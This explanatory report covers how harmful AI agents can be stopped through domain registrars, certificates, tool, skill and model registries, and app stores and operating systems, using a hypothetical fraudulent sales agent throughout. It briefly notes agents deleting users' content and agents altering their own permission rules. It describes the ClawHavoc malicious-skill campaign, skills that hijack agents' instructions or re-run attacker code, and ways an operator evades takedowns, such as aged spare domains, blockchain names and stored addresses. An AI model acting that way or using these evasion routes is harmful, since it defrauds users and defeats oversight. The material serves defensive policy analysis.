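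Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents*, counted the lookups that these designs need. With ANS, a caller queries several DNS records and then the agent registry. They argue that one DNS record could hold everything, and estimate that the reply would be 1,026 bytes, within the 1,232 bytes that operators recommend for a single packet. Because data on live agents are scarce, they based the estimate on the addresses of ordinary web services and the names of MCP tools. A single record would be faster, but it would remove the agent registry's chance to refuse. Domain companies would keep theirs, including Verisign, which runs the .com registry and employs the four researchers.

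The IETF has not chosen a design for agent discovery. Its working group on the subject was chartered in October 2026. Under the charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the group will consider building on DNS, but managing agents' identities, evaluating trust and searching the wider internet are out of scope for now. The eventual standard may therefore specify how to look up an agent without specifying who can withdraw its name.

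ANP agents can register with search services, which are a separate kind of directory. A search service can delist an agent, but this doesn't affect callers who already have the agent's address, and the agent can register with another service. Delisting is most effective when most buyers rely on one directory.

### From complaint to suspension

A registrar sells domain names to the public. A registry, such as Verisign for .com, keeps the master list of names with a given ending.

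1. A victim of the laptop fraud looks up the domain's registration record, which names the registrar and gives a contact for reporting abuse. The victim sends the offers with their full headers, copies of the shop's pages and the request for a deposit.
2. The registrar confirms receipt, which its contract requires, according to Domain Incite, a news site on the domain industry. It then checks whether the customer is responsible or somebody has broken into an honest customer's site. If it was a break-in, the site's host can remove the harmful pages and leave the rest online.
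3. If the registrar decides to act, it puts the name on hold. It normally also blocks a transfer, so that the owner cannot take the name to another registrar.
4. If the registrar does nothing, the victim can complain to the registry. The registry can refer the case back to the registrar or impose its own hold, which the registrar cannot lift.
5. A court can order either company to act. An order to the registry works even when the registrar is abroad, as long as the registry is within the court's reach. The court can also have the name redirected to a server run by investigators, who can then see which machines still try to contact the agent.
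6. The registry removes the name from the list that it publishes to the rest of the internet. New lookups fail, but other DNS servers may keep an old answer for a while. For .com names that can take up to two days, so some visitors still get through.

A hold applies to the whole domain, including everything other people run under it. A did:wba domain can host many agents in separate folders, and the 56 Smithery tool servers that responded in Sohail's sample all shared one domain. Where a platform owns the domain, asking the platform to remove one agent is better than asking the registrar to suspend the whole domain.

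### Abuse that registrars must act on

Since April 5, 2024, contracts with the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) have required accredited registrars to act promptly to stop or disrupt "DNS Abuse" when they have evidence of it. Registries have a similar duty, but Domain Incite's *ICANN approves domain takedown rules* explains that they may meet it by referring the name to the registrar. webhosting.today reports that the updated .com agreement extends this duty to Verisign, which previously only had to publish a contact for complaints.

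ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations* limits DNS abuse to malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (diverting a genuine site's visitors to a fake one) and spam that delivers any of the other four. This definition depends on how a domain is used, so it should apply whether a person or an agent runs the site. A registrar would have to act against an agent that spread malware from its domain or copied a bank's login page.

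A registrar would probably not have to act against the laptop agent. Taking deposits for nonexistent goods is ordinary fraud, and the unwanted emails don't count as DNS Abuse unless they lead to something else on the list. That would change if the shop imitated a real dealer to collect card details, which is phishing. The registrar may still choose to suspend the shop under its own terms of service. The duty ICANN imposes also does not extend to country-code endings, whose operators set their own rules. One of these is .ai, Anguilla's ending, which is popular with AI companies.

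The duty has had some effect. ICANN (2024) reported that in the first two months its enforcement led registrars to suspend 2,528 names and disable 328 phishing sites. These figures exclude names that registrars suspended without ICANN's involvement. Like a count of closed accounts, they are also weak evidence that the effect lasts, because somebody who loses a name can buy another within minutes.

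### What still works without the name

After a suspension the laptop agent's program is still running, and much of what it does never depended on its domain.

| Activity | After the name stops resolving |
|---|---|
| New buyers' agents look for its agent card | They cannot find it |
| A buyer's agent connects to a stored numerical address | This works until the server moves or its certificate expires |
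| The agent uses an access pass that a service has already issued | This works until the pass expires |
| The agent emails offers from its own domain | Many mail servers reject them, and replies don't arrive |
| The agent emails offers from an address on another domain | This works |
| The agent calls its model, searches the web and pays rent | This works |

Stored addresses may become more common, since Mozley and colleagues want a client that has found an agent once to be able to reuse the connection details. In their examples, DNS servers discard a record after an hour, but an agent that copies the address into its own notes can keep it indefinitely. Once the laptop agent changes hosts, however, the stored address no longer works, and the suspended name can't direct callers to the new host. Suspending the name therefore makes a later server shutdown more effective.

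Access passes are usually a smaller problem. The pass in the Community Group's example lasts 24 hours, so the agent could keep using that service for up to a day after losing its domain.

### Certificates

A server uses a certificate to prove that it controls the name a visitor asked for. Companies and nonprofits called certificate authorities issue certificates after checking that the applicant controls the domain, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. The authorities don't check whether the applicant is honest, so the laptop shop can get a certificate in minutes, often for free. Browsers warn visitors away from sites without a certificate, and most agent programs refuse to connect to them.

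When an authority revokes a certificate, the revocation only has an effect if the visitor's software checks for it. Browsers traditionally checked with the authority and loaded the site anyway if they got no answer, because otherwise an outage at the authority would have blocked every site that relied on it. Many browsers now use lists compiled by the browser makers, some of which are incomplete. The libraries that programs use to make web requests often don't check for revocation unless the programmer turns it on, so revocation is less effective against agents' traffic than against people's.

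Refusing to renew a certificate is slower but more dependable, since nearly all software checks the expiry date. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025), where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime in steps from 398 days to 47. *47-Day TLS Certificates*, a guide updated in November 2026, gives the date of each step. The last two columns below assume that a server renews when a third of the lifetime remains, as renewal software commonly does. A certificate of lifetime L then has between L/3 and L left when renewals stop, or 2L/3 on average.

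| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Shortest wait for expiry | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 133 days | 265 days |
| March 15, 2026 (current limit) | 200 days | 67 days | 133 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 33 days | 67 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 16 days | 31 days |

Many certificates already have shorter lives than the limit. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues them for free, has long used 90 days.

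A refusal by one certificate authority stops little, because the agent can apply to another. But once the domain is on hold, no authority can complete a new check of who controls it. Until March 2026, an authority could rely on an earlier check for up to 398 days. The same vote cuts this to 10 days in stages, the first of which is already in effect. Under the 2029 limits, a laptop agent that loses its domain would also lose its valid certificate within about two months. Buyers' agents that had stored its address would then stop connecting if they check certificates. ANS would be stricter, because its version-specific identity certificates can only come from a private authority, and an agent refused by that authority could not apply elsewhere.

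### Blockchain names

Some naming systems have no registrar. The best known is the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), in which a program on the Ethereum blockchain records who owns each name ending in .eth. Only the holder of the owner's cryptographic key can change what a name points to. Nobody can put a name on hold in response to a complaint, so a court would have to compel the owner to give up the key. A name expires if nobody pays the renewal fee, but an agent with money in its wallet could pay it.

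Most browsers cannot look up .eth names on their own, so visitors typically go through a gateway, an ordinary website that reads the blockchain and fetches the content. The gateway's operator can refuse particular names. The gateway also depends on a conventional registrar for its own domain name. In 2022 the domain of one popular gateway, eth.link, lapsed, and the developers of ENS went to court to get it back.

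Agents could avoid gateways more easily than people can, because their programs can include software that reads the blockchain without one. This software usually connects through a company that runs blockchain servers, which can also refuse service, but an operator can run their own server instead. Then others can act only on what the name points to, usually a machine at a hosting company or stored files that somebody has to keep online. A blockchain name protects an agent from action by a registrar, but most buyers won't see the agent.

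Developers of agent protocols have also looked beyond domains. In *Agent Name System (ANS)*, a separate proposal with a similar name, Song and Yuan (2026) describe names that lead to cryptographic identifiers in a decentralized network. Their draft expired in September 2026 without a newer version. Courtney and colleagues list blockchain identifiers as future work, but the names in their system still depend on domains.

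### Agents that wait and agents that reach out

Losing a name is most damaging to an agent that other people or agents have to find. The earlier formula for repeated takedowns, f = u / (u + d), gives the share of time an agent is active, where u is how long a name lasts before suspension and d is how long the agent takes to resume business under a new one. If a registrar always takes five days to act, a shop that depends on buyers finding it might need 20 days to get back into search results and directories, so it would do business 5/25, or 20%, of the time. An agent that emails strangers might need three hours to set up a new domain, so it would be active about 98% of the time.

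These figures are invented, and the second is probably too high for an unattended agent, since its program may be unable to buy a domain or set up an email account to use it. Mail services also distrust new domains. But an attentive operator can buy names in advance and let them age, which brings d close to zero.

An agent that breaks into other people's systems, or posts through social network accounts, can work without a public name, using only outgoing connections from a rented server. Suspending a domain would matter only if the agent used it to receive instructions or if the services it contacts demanded proof of identity tied to it. The laptop fraud relies on strangers replying to its emails and on a plausible shop, so suspension is worth requesting on the first day, along with a complaint to the email service that sends the offers.

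## Removing tools, skills and model files from registries

An agent that has lost its domain name can still use the tools installed on its server. Those tools, and sometimes the model too, come from a registry, a catalogue of files that agents or their operators can install. The organization that runs a registry can remove an entry to stop new downloads, but it usually cannot remove copies already installed.

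Removing tools from registries would do little to stop the laptop agent. It needs tools for searching the web and sending email, which honest firms also use, so a registry has no reason to remove them. Removal is more useful when the tool itself does the harm, for instance by making its users' agents send passwords to a stranger.

### What agents download, and from where

MCP servers that run on the user's own machine are usually distributed as software packages. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes NPM and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, as the default places to publish them.

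A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of task, such as summarizing a spreadsheet. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), the agent loads the folder's main file into the text it works from. The instructions may tell it to run scripts from the folder, and those scripts have all the agent's privileges. Model files come from hubs. The best known is Hugging Face, which has more than three million models, according to TechRadar's *The planets aligned*.

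A registry can refuse to hand out a file that it stores, but if it only lists the file, anyone who has the address can still fetch it after the entry is deleted. According to its documentation, the official MCP registry holds only descriptions of packages, while the code stays at NPM, PyPI or similar services. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From Docs to Descriptions* that the catalogues MCP.so and PulseMCP send users on to GitHub, the site where many developers store and share code. If GitHub takes down a tool's repository, the links in both catalogues stop working, but removing a tool from MCP.so does not remove it from GitHub. ClawHub, the main marketplace for skills that extend the open-source agent program OpenClaw, stores the skill packages itself.

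### From a report to a removal

A removal usually starts when a user or a security company reports a tool. The registry's staff then check it, often with automatic scanners. Skills are harder to check than ordinary code because, as *ASTELD* (2026) points out, the harm can lie entirely in plain-language instructions. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which analyzes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, describes attackers who disguise credential theft as authentication setup. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compares three scanners and reports that they disagree. A registry that acts on any single alarm will therefore miss fewer harmful skills than one that waits for all three, but it will also remove more harmless ones.

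The registry's rules then determine whether a confirmed problem justifies removal. The MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* describes the official registry as "quite permissive". Its maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, so a working tool stays listed even if it is also useful to fraudsters. They take entries down by hand and leave code scanning to others. Catalogues that copy the registry's data can set stricter rules.

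Delisting hides an entry from people who search for it. In the official MCP registry, a removed entry gets the status "deleted" and disappears from the normal list, but callers can request deleted entries as well. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much the registry removes, although entries that publishers withdrew themselves would inflate the count. The registry can attach a short message to an entry, such as a warning, but a program receives it only if it queries the registry about that tool again.

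Blocking downloads takes a further step at whichever service stores the file, and disabling installed copies is harder still.

| Registry | What it can remove | Copies already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Official MCP registry, MCP.so, PulseMCP | The listing | Keep working |
| NPM, PyPI | The package | Keep working, unless the program downloads the package again |
| ClawHub | The skill package | Keep working until the user deletes them |
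| Smithery and Glama, for tools that they host | The running tool | Stop, because every call goes through the marketplace |
| Hugging Face | The model files | Keep working, except for models running on Hugging Face's own servers |

Only a marketplace that runs the tool can dependably disable it for everyone. Elsewhere, a removal affects an installed copy only if the program on the user's machine checks the registry again, as some do. For example, Stein adds Playwright, Microsoft's tool for controlling a browser, with a command that requests the latest version from NPM. If NPM blocked such a package, an agent that fetched it at every start would lose the tool at the next restart, but an agent with a saved copy of a particular version would be unaffected.

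Because of this reliance on fresh downloads, removing a package from NPM can be very disruptive. In March 2016 a developer withdrew left-pad, an eleven-line package that many others depended on. Software projects around the world failed to build until NPM restored it about two hours later.

For a malicious skill, the delay before removal matters more than the removal, which only prevents new installations from that marketplace. If a skill gains 50 users a day and the marketplace removes it after six days, 300 agents still have it. Somebody has to find their owners and persuade them to delete it, and the marketplace cannot warn them if it counts downloads without recording who made them.

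### Malicious skills on ClawHub

The largest published case is a campaign researchers call ClawHavoc, which filled the ClawHub marketplace with malicious skills. The security company Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and disclosed the campaign on February 1. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers gave their skills names close to those of popular ones and inflated download counts and ratings to rank above them. The skills installed programs that stole saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallet data and access keys for AI models.

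Estimates of the scale vary widely. *ASTELD* cites the figures from Koi and Bitdefender below, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites Antiy's. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's figure and the study of several registries.

| Who counted | Malicious skills | Skills in the registry or sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, first audit of ClawHub | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
| Bitdefender, later scan of ClawHub | More than 824 | More than 10,700 | About 8% |
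| Cisco, on ClawHub, March 2026 | More than 800 | About 4,000, implied by the share | Roughly 20% |
| Antiy, on ClawHub, by February 5 | At least 1,184 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Study of several public registries | 157 | 98,380 | 0.16% |

Cisco and Bitdefender found similar numbers of malicious skills, so their shares differ mainly because they assumed registries of different sizes. The study of several registries counted only skills whose malicious behavior the researchers had confirmed, which partly explains its much lower figure. For a typical skill on a typical registry, 0.16% is probably a better estimate than 20%. In that study's sample, a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless skills would raise about 980 false alarms, six times the number of malicious skills.

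Antiy traced the 1,184 skills on its list to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677. *ASTELD* attributes 354 to the most active account, which must come from a later count than Koi's first audit, since that audit found only 341 malicious skills. By either figure, a few accounts published a large share of the malicious skills, and closing all twelve would have dealt with every skill on Antiy's list.

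Attackers could easily return after a removal, however. Publishing on ClawHub required only a skill file and a GitHub account at least a week old, and attackers could prepare spare accounts in advance. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found that attackers republished the same skill under new names or new authors, often uploading many at a time.

All these figures count the malicious skills that researchers found, which may be quite different from the number that ClawHub removed. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* reports 76 malicious skills confirmed by hand but leaves some out of its published examples, partly because some were still active, meaning people could still install them.

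Deleting only a skill's folder may also leave the agent compromised. *MalSkillBench* describes a skill called project-init that, once activated, makes the agent download and run the attacker's code at the start of every later session, even if the user never calls the skill again. Two other skills rewrite the agent's standing instructions. Because project-init downloads the code each time, a hosting company can stop it from reaching infected agents, wherever they run, by shutting down the server that supplies it. Keys and passwords that the attacker has already copied remain usable until their owners replace them.

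### How many catalogues list the same tool

The 2025 survey of MCP marketplaces by Guo and colleagues shows why a single delisting may achieve little. They crawled six catalogues and found 16,950 distinct server entries. After they discarded placeholders, inactive copies and other low-value projects, 8,060 valid servers remained, 7,223 of them on MCP.so.

Guo and colleagues give two estimates of the overlap between marketplaces. In their introduction, they report that 41.9% of projects appeared in more than one marketplace and 6.9% in four or more. In their results section, the figures are 32.3% and 5.5%.

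Their counts for the individual marketplaces suggest that both estimates are too low. The six catalogues had 19,346 valid server listings between them, or 2.4 for each of the 8,060 servers. Now take the higher estimate and assume the greatest overlap it allows, with every server in the four-or-more group listed in all six catalogues and every server in the middle group listed in three:

0.581 × 1 + 0.350 × 3 + 0.069 × 6 ≈ 2.05

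Even then, the average is only 2.05 listings per server. Either the overlap was greater than reported, or the method of matching entries merged some distinct servers.

Somebody who wants a tool delisted should expect to write to two or three catalogues, and more if the tool is popular. It's usually better to start with the service that stores the code, because removing the code there breaks the links in every catalogue that points to it. But deleting a tool's GitHub repository doesn't remove its NPM package or the copies of the repository that other GitHub users have made.

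Equivalent tools also make removal less effective. If an agent is connected to several MCP servers that do the same job and loses one, its model can pick another. Wang and colleagues tested how models choose between such servers and found that they picked one with a well-written description 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. This suggests that a malicious publisher can attract agents by writing a better description than honest competitors.

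### Which removals would matter

Stein studied 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026, sorting them by what they do and estimating their popularity from NPM and PyPI downloads. The results give some idea of which removals would affect many agents.

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on an outside system | 36% | 65% |
| Only reads | 51% | 32% |
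| Helps the agent reason | 13% | 3% |

The rise from 27% to 65% that Acharya and Gupta cite is in the share of downloads that go to acting tools, but barely a third of the tools on offer can change anything.

Downloads are also concentrated in two overlapping groups. Tools from registered companies such as Microsoft, Google and Stripe make up 5% of tools, but the servers that offer them account for 45 million of 78 million downloads, or 58%. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser, make up 14% of tools and 45% of downloads. Removing a general-purpose tool would affect many agents, nearly all of them lawful, and a harmful agent could switch to a similar tool. Removing one of the thousands of tools that hardly anyone downloads would affect almost nobody.

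Tools built for one dangerous purpose are better targets for removal. Stein argues that narrow tools are easier to govern because their risks are clear, whereas a browser tool can fetch either a necessary file or malware. But a registry that removed one payment tool would leave many others, since the number of public MCP servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. There are fewer payment companies behind those servers, and they can refuse a transaction whichever tool requests it.

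NPM and PyPI could not remove most of these tools. Stein matched only 3,854 of 19,388 servers, about a fifth, to packages on either registry. Most of the others came from a search of GitHub, where users can copy the code directly. Microsoft owns both GitHub and NPM, so it could remove tools from both. The nonprofit Python Software Foundation runs PyPI. Stein's download figures don't include saved copies or private mirrors.

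Registries may become weaker control points as agents get better at writing software. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new MCP servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. An agent that can write and run code could make its own version of a simple tool, such as one that passes messages to an email service, instead of downloading it. The email service would still have to accept the messages.

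### Model hubs

A hub can stop offering a model within minutes, but copies of popular models spread quickly. In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, an open-weight language model, shortly after its release because they had not completed a required toxicity test. Other users had already downloaded it and uploaded copies to Hugging Face. In August 2024, the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, and another account then offered a mirror there. In both cases the publisher decided to remove the model, and that decision did not bind anyone else.

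A hub such as Hugging Face can remove every copy of a model from its own servers, which the publisher cannot do. Exact copies are easy to find because identical files produce identical digital fingerprints. Compressed or retrained versions don't match and need a separate search. Hugging Face cannot remove files from other hubs, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or from the computers of people who have already downloaded them. In 2022 it disabled access to GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an offensive internet forum, but copies continued to circulate elsewhere.

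None of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed is addressed to hubs. The closest power in the survey is the European Commission's authority to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such an order could force a developer to delete its own files from Hugging Face, but it would not cover copies uploaded by other people.

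General internet law, which Perez did not survey, also applies to hubs. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content, and copyright owners in the United States can demand that a site take down infringing files. Neither route is much use against a model that is dangerous but lawful to share. Removing such a model depends on the hub's own policy, and therefore on who owns the hub.

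That may soon change. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia promised to keep the hub open and neutral between suppliers. According to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, which summarizes a Reuters report, US Justice Department officials have asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

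The purchase could change how willing the hub is to remove content, though it would not give the hub any new technical means of doing so. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep open-weight models available, because many people run them on its chips. It also needs US government licenses to export its most advanced chips to some countries, which could make it more responsive to an official request than an independent Hugging Face would be. TechRadar quotes a warning in Nvidia's regulatory filing that government restrictions "may negatively impact our business and the Hugging Face platform".

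Developers may also move from Hugging Face to other hubs. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) suggests that rival chip companies, which use Hugging Face to test and optimize their hardware, may be less willing to rely on it under Nvidia's ownership. If they and their customers published models on several other hubs, anyone trying to remove a model would have to persuade more companies.

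## Blocking agents through app stores, browsers and operating systems

Many people get their agents as phone apps, desktop programs or browser extensions. The company behind the phone, browser or operating system can block these agents on the user's device, which a registry normally cannot do. Apple, Google and Microsoft hold most of this power.

The laptop agent runs on rented servers, so these companies can't act on it directly. But suppose its operator also publishes a free "sales assistant" for phones and computers, which secretly sends the same fraudulent offers from its users' email accounts, and a thousand well-meaning people install it.

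### Listings, installed copies and permissions

A store can refuse to list the assistant or remove it later. As with a registry, this leaves installed copies working.

Disabling an app also stops copies that are already installed. In January 2019 Apple revoked the certificate Facebook used to sign apps for its own staff, because Facebook had used it to distribute a data-gathering app to the public. iPhones could then no longer open any app signed with that certificate, including those employees used for daily work. A browser maker can also disable a single extension. In February 2021 Google removed The Great Suspender, a popular Chrome extension that had come to contain malware, and disabled it in users' browsers.

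A vendor can also withhold a permission, which leaves the assistant installed but unable to act. To send offers through somebody's email app, the assistant has to read the screen and press buttons in that app, and the operating system controls whether it is allowed to.

| Where the agent runs | Who can refuse a listing | Who can disable installed copies | How a user can install it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
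| iPhone | Apple | Apple, by revoking the developer's certificate | In the EU, through other stores, after a check by Apple |
| Android phone | Google, Samsung and other store owners | Google, through its malware scanner | By downloading it directly, with extra steps where Google's new rules apply |
| Windows PC | Microsoft, for its own store only | Microsoft, through its antivirus program; the employer, on a work PC | By downloading it from the web |
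| Mac | Apple, for its own store only | Apple, by revoking the developer's certificate | By downloading it from the web |
| Chrome extension | Google | Google; the employer, on a managed browser | By loading it in developer mode |

### Apple's review of agent apps

Apple reviews each app before it appears in the App Store. Its rules forbid apps from running code that changes what they or other apps do. In March 2026 Apple used this rule to block updates to some popular "vibe coding" apps, which let people build software by describing it to an AI agent. According to MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, agent apps in general pose a similar problem because they can build small programs as they work. In May Apple was designing a way to allow them in the store, but details were not available.

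Blocking updates is a mild measure, since it leaves the current version in use. In June 2026, Apple set out a series of steps for apps that carry users' content, which MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reproduces. Apple first asks the developer to remove the offending content and submit a plan. Depending on the answer, it may take the app down until the developer shows improvement. For egregious or repeated violations, it can remove the app at once and expel the developer from its program, which would affect the developer's other apps. Apple had earlier threatened to remove Grok, xAI's chatbot, over sexualized images, though users could still have reached it on the web.

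Reviewers can judge only what an app does when they look at it. Apple's guidelines, which it updated in October 2026, forbid developers from misrepresenting an app during review and revealing harmful features after approval, according to Cybernews. Agents make this rule harder to enforce because an operator, such as the sales assistant's, could change an agent's instructions on a server without giving Apple a new version to review. Removal can also come late. Freecash, an app that offered people money for watching TikTok videos while it collected their data, reached second place in the US App Store in January 2026, and MacRumors reported its removal in mid-April.

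For the sales assistant, the iPhone's permissions would be a bigger obstacle than the review. Apple gives outside developers no way to press buttons in other companies' apps, so the assistant could not operate the user's email app. It would have to ask the user to connect the email account over the internet, and the email provider could then cut that connection.

### Android's developer verification

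Android users can install apps from outside the official stores, which is called sideloading. A sideloaded app may ask to use Android's accessibility service, which is meant to help people with disabilities and lets a program read the screen and press buttons for the user. The user has to turn the service on, and recent versions of Android make this harder for sideloaded apps. Android therefore leaves the decision mostly to the user, whom the sales assistant has already deceived.

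Google is now adding an identity check on developers. It announced the plan in August 2025 and softened it that November after critics objected that it would effectively end sideloading, according to Jacobs in *Android won't kill sideloading after all*. Developers must give Google a legal name, address, email address and phone number, and in some cases government identification, and then register their apps. The check took effect on September 30, 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google's *Android developer verification* lists seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store. The worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 and will reach every source of apps over several months, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*.

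The check verifies the developer's identity, not what the app does, so a fraudster with somebody else's documents might pass it. It would still help to stop an agent. Today, if Google removes the sales assistant from its store, the operator can offer it through another one. Once the check covers every source, Google could cancel the developer's registration and block new installs and updates from all of them. But the phone applies the rule only when it installs or updates an app, according to Business Standard's *Google kicks off Android developer verification process, shares timeline*. Copies already on phones would keep running unless Google's malware scanner disabled them.

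Users can still choose to install unregistered apps. Business Standard describes a one-time procedure in which the user changes a setting, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone and waits a day. The phone then accepts unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely, with warnings. Simons (2026) confirms in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* that the 24-hour wait is part of the worldwide rollout. A fraudster who has to hurry victims into installing something would probably lose many of them during the wait, but someone who knowingly wants a banned agent has to wait only one day, once. Students and hobbyists can also share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification.

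Google says registered apps account for more than 99% of Android installs. This suggests that most people will never notice the change, but it is of little use for judging the effect on independent developers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Android Dev Verification Amid Openness Debate*, Google automatically registers eligible apps already in its store, so the figure may mostly reflect how many installs come from Google Play.

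Google's analysis found malware more than 90 times as often in sideloaded apps as in apps from Google Play. But Google Play scans and reviews apps as well as checking developers' identities, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference an identity check alone would remove.

### Windows and execution containers

A program on a Windows PC traditionally runs with most of the rights of the person who started it, so the sales assistant could open the user's files and send email there without special permission from Windows. Microsoft is trying to change this for agents. In June 2026 it released a preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, which limit the files and network addresses an agent can use, according to its *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026). Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that the finished version followed on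 October 7.

*Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's announcement of that version, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent may read and change the site's files, but may only read the live server's settings. If it tries to change those settings to finish faster, Windows should block the attempt. Unlike the permission rules in an agent's own program, which the agent may be able to alter or ignore, a container's rules are outside the agent's control.

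Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes four types of container, of different strengths, that developers can choose from. The lightest isolates a single process, for example to run code that a model has just written. A session container gives the agent its own account, desktop and clipboard, so it can work for hours without seeing what the user is doing. A third type holds Linux programs, and an experimental fourth runs the agent in a small virtual machine. Developers also choose whether to block forbidden operations, block and record them, or only record them. Containers in the last mode do not stop agents from carrying out those operations.

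The main weakness of the containers is that the developer has to adopt them. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot support them. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that OpenClaw already uses them and that Hermes Agent plans to. This matters because people run both programs on their own machines. The sales assistant's operator has no reason to adopt the containers. Even inside one, the assistant could send its offers if the user had allowed it to use email.

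Employers have more power over work PCs. On November 17, 2026, Microsoft announced that administrators can use Intune, its device management service, to mark Windows PCs that run particular unapproved agents as noncompliant, and can then block those PCs from company systems. It is also rolling out a way for administrators to set the container limits for supported agents.

Blocking the whole PC also cuts the employee off from company systems until the agent is gone. Meanwhile, the agent may continue to act on anything outside the company. The policy identifies programs by the product codes in their Windows installers, so it would presumably miss an agent that an employee set up without such an installer. Microsoft's detection tools now cover 60 types of agent that run on a PC, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026). Microsoft is also giving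 more of these agents their own identities, as Sherlock of ProCircular advises, which would let a company block an agent without cutting off the employee.

On a home PC, no administrator can block an agent on the user's behalf. A Mac offers slightly more protection, since macOS asks the user before a program can record the screen or control other programs. As on Android, this works only if the user recognizes that the request is deceptive.

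### Browser extensions

A browser extension can work inside websites where the user has already logged in. If the sales assistant were an extension, it could write offers in the user's webmail without having the password.

Google runs the main store for Chrome extensions, Microsoft runs one for Edge and Mozilla runs one for Firefox. Each can refuse an extension or switch off installed copies of a harmful one. Users can restrict the sites on which a Chrome extension works, and employers can allow only extensions they have approved. However, users can load a banned extension's files in the browser's developer mode. An agent's developer can also avoid extension stores by building a browser, as Perplexity did with Comet.

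Removals like that of The Great Suspender show that a store can stop an extension quickly once it has identified malware, but they are weaker evidence of how a store would treat an agent that openly does what its user asks. Google's store has carried an Anthropic extension that lets Claude click and type in Chrome, even though Google has a competing agent in the browser.

### Gatekeepers that sell agents of their own

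Apple blocked the updates to vibe-coding apps while it was rebuilding its assistant, Siri, to compete with ChatGPT and Claude. According to MacRumors, Apple was also asking developers to let Siri book flights and send calendar invitations through their apps. Some hesitated because they feared Apple would later charge commissions. The new Siri uses a version of Google's Gemini model, so Apple and Google, which own the two main phone operating systems, both have a commercial interest in Gemini. They could use safety rules to keep rival agents out.

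Opponents of Google's developer check make a broader version of this objection. Privacy and free-software groups argue in an open letter that central registration extends Google's control beyond its own store and burdens small developers with fees and identity checks. A petition against the plan had more than 318,500 signatures by November 2026, according to Cybernews. Campaigners also point out that the procedure for unregistered apps comes through Google Play Services, which Google can update without a new version of Android. Google could therefore restrict or remove the procedure at any time, which would make it easier to stop both harmful agents and competitors.

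The counterargument is that agents cause harm and someone must be able to block them. Agents have deleted users' content, and a reviewer cannot check code that an agent has yet to write. Apple's rule against such code also predates the current agents. The timing of the March decision fits either explanation. Stronger evidence would be whether Apple lets rival agents do what Siri can do if they accept the same safeguards. If it refuses, security is a poor explanation.

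The European Union has written part of this test into law. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple and Google to allow other app stores and to give outside developers the same access to operating-system features as their own services have. They may still take measures to protect the device if they justify them as necessary and proportionate. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google should provide this access to competing AI services on Android. Under these rules, a company can still remove the sales assistant for fraud, but it would struggle to justify a ban on all agents except its own.

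China, by contrast, requires app stores to refuse or remove apps that break its 2026 measures on human-like AI services. The measures cover services that imitate a human personality, such as companion chatbots, so they probably would not apply to an agent that books couriers. Perez found binding duties to stop AI systems in only seven of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed.

### Consumer devices and servers

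Nearly every phone runs Apple's or Google's software and most PCs run Microsoft's, so these companies reach most consumers. But they may control only the app through which people use an agent. ChatGPT's agent, for example, runs on OpenAI's computers. If Apple removed the ChatGPT app, iPhone users could still give the agent tasks through the website, and tasks already under way would continue.

App stores, browsers and operating systems offer almost no way to block agents that run on servers. A server typically runs Linux, which anyone can install and modify, and its operator decides which programs may run. Microsoft's lightest containers also work on Linux, but on a server the operator would be using them to limit its own agent.

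Suppose that in the laptop fraud, the 1,000 installed assistants each send 20 offers a day, or 20,000 in total, while the two server copies each send 500 an hour, or 24,000 a day in total. If Apple, Google and Microsoft disabled every assistant, they would stop 99.8% of the copies but only 45% of the offers. The offers they stopped might be the more harmful ones, though, because they come from real people's email accounts and some go to people who know the sender.

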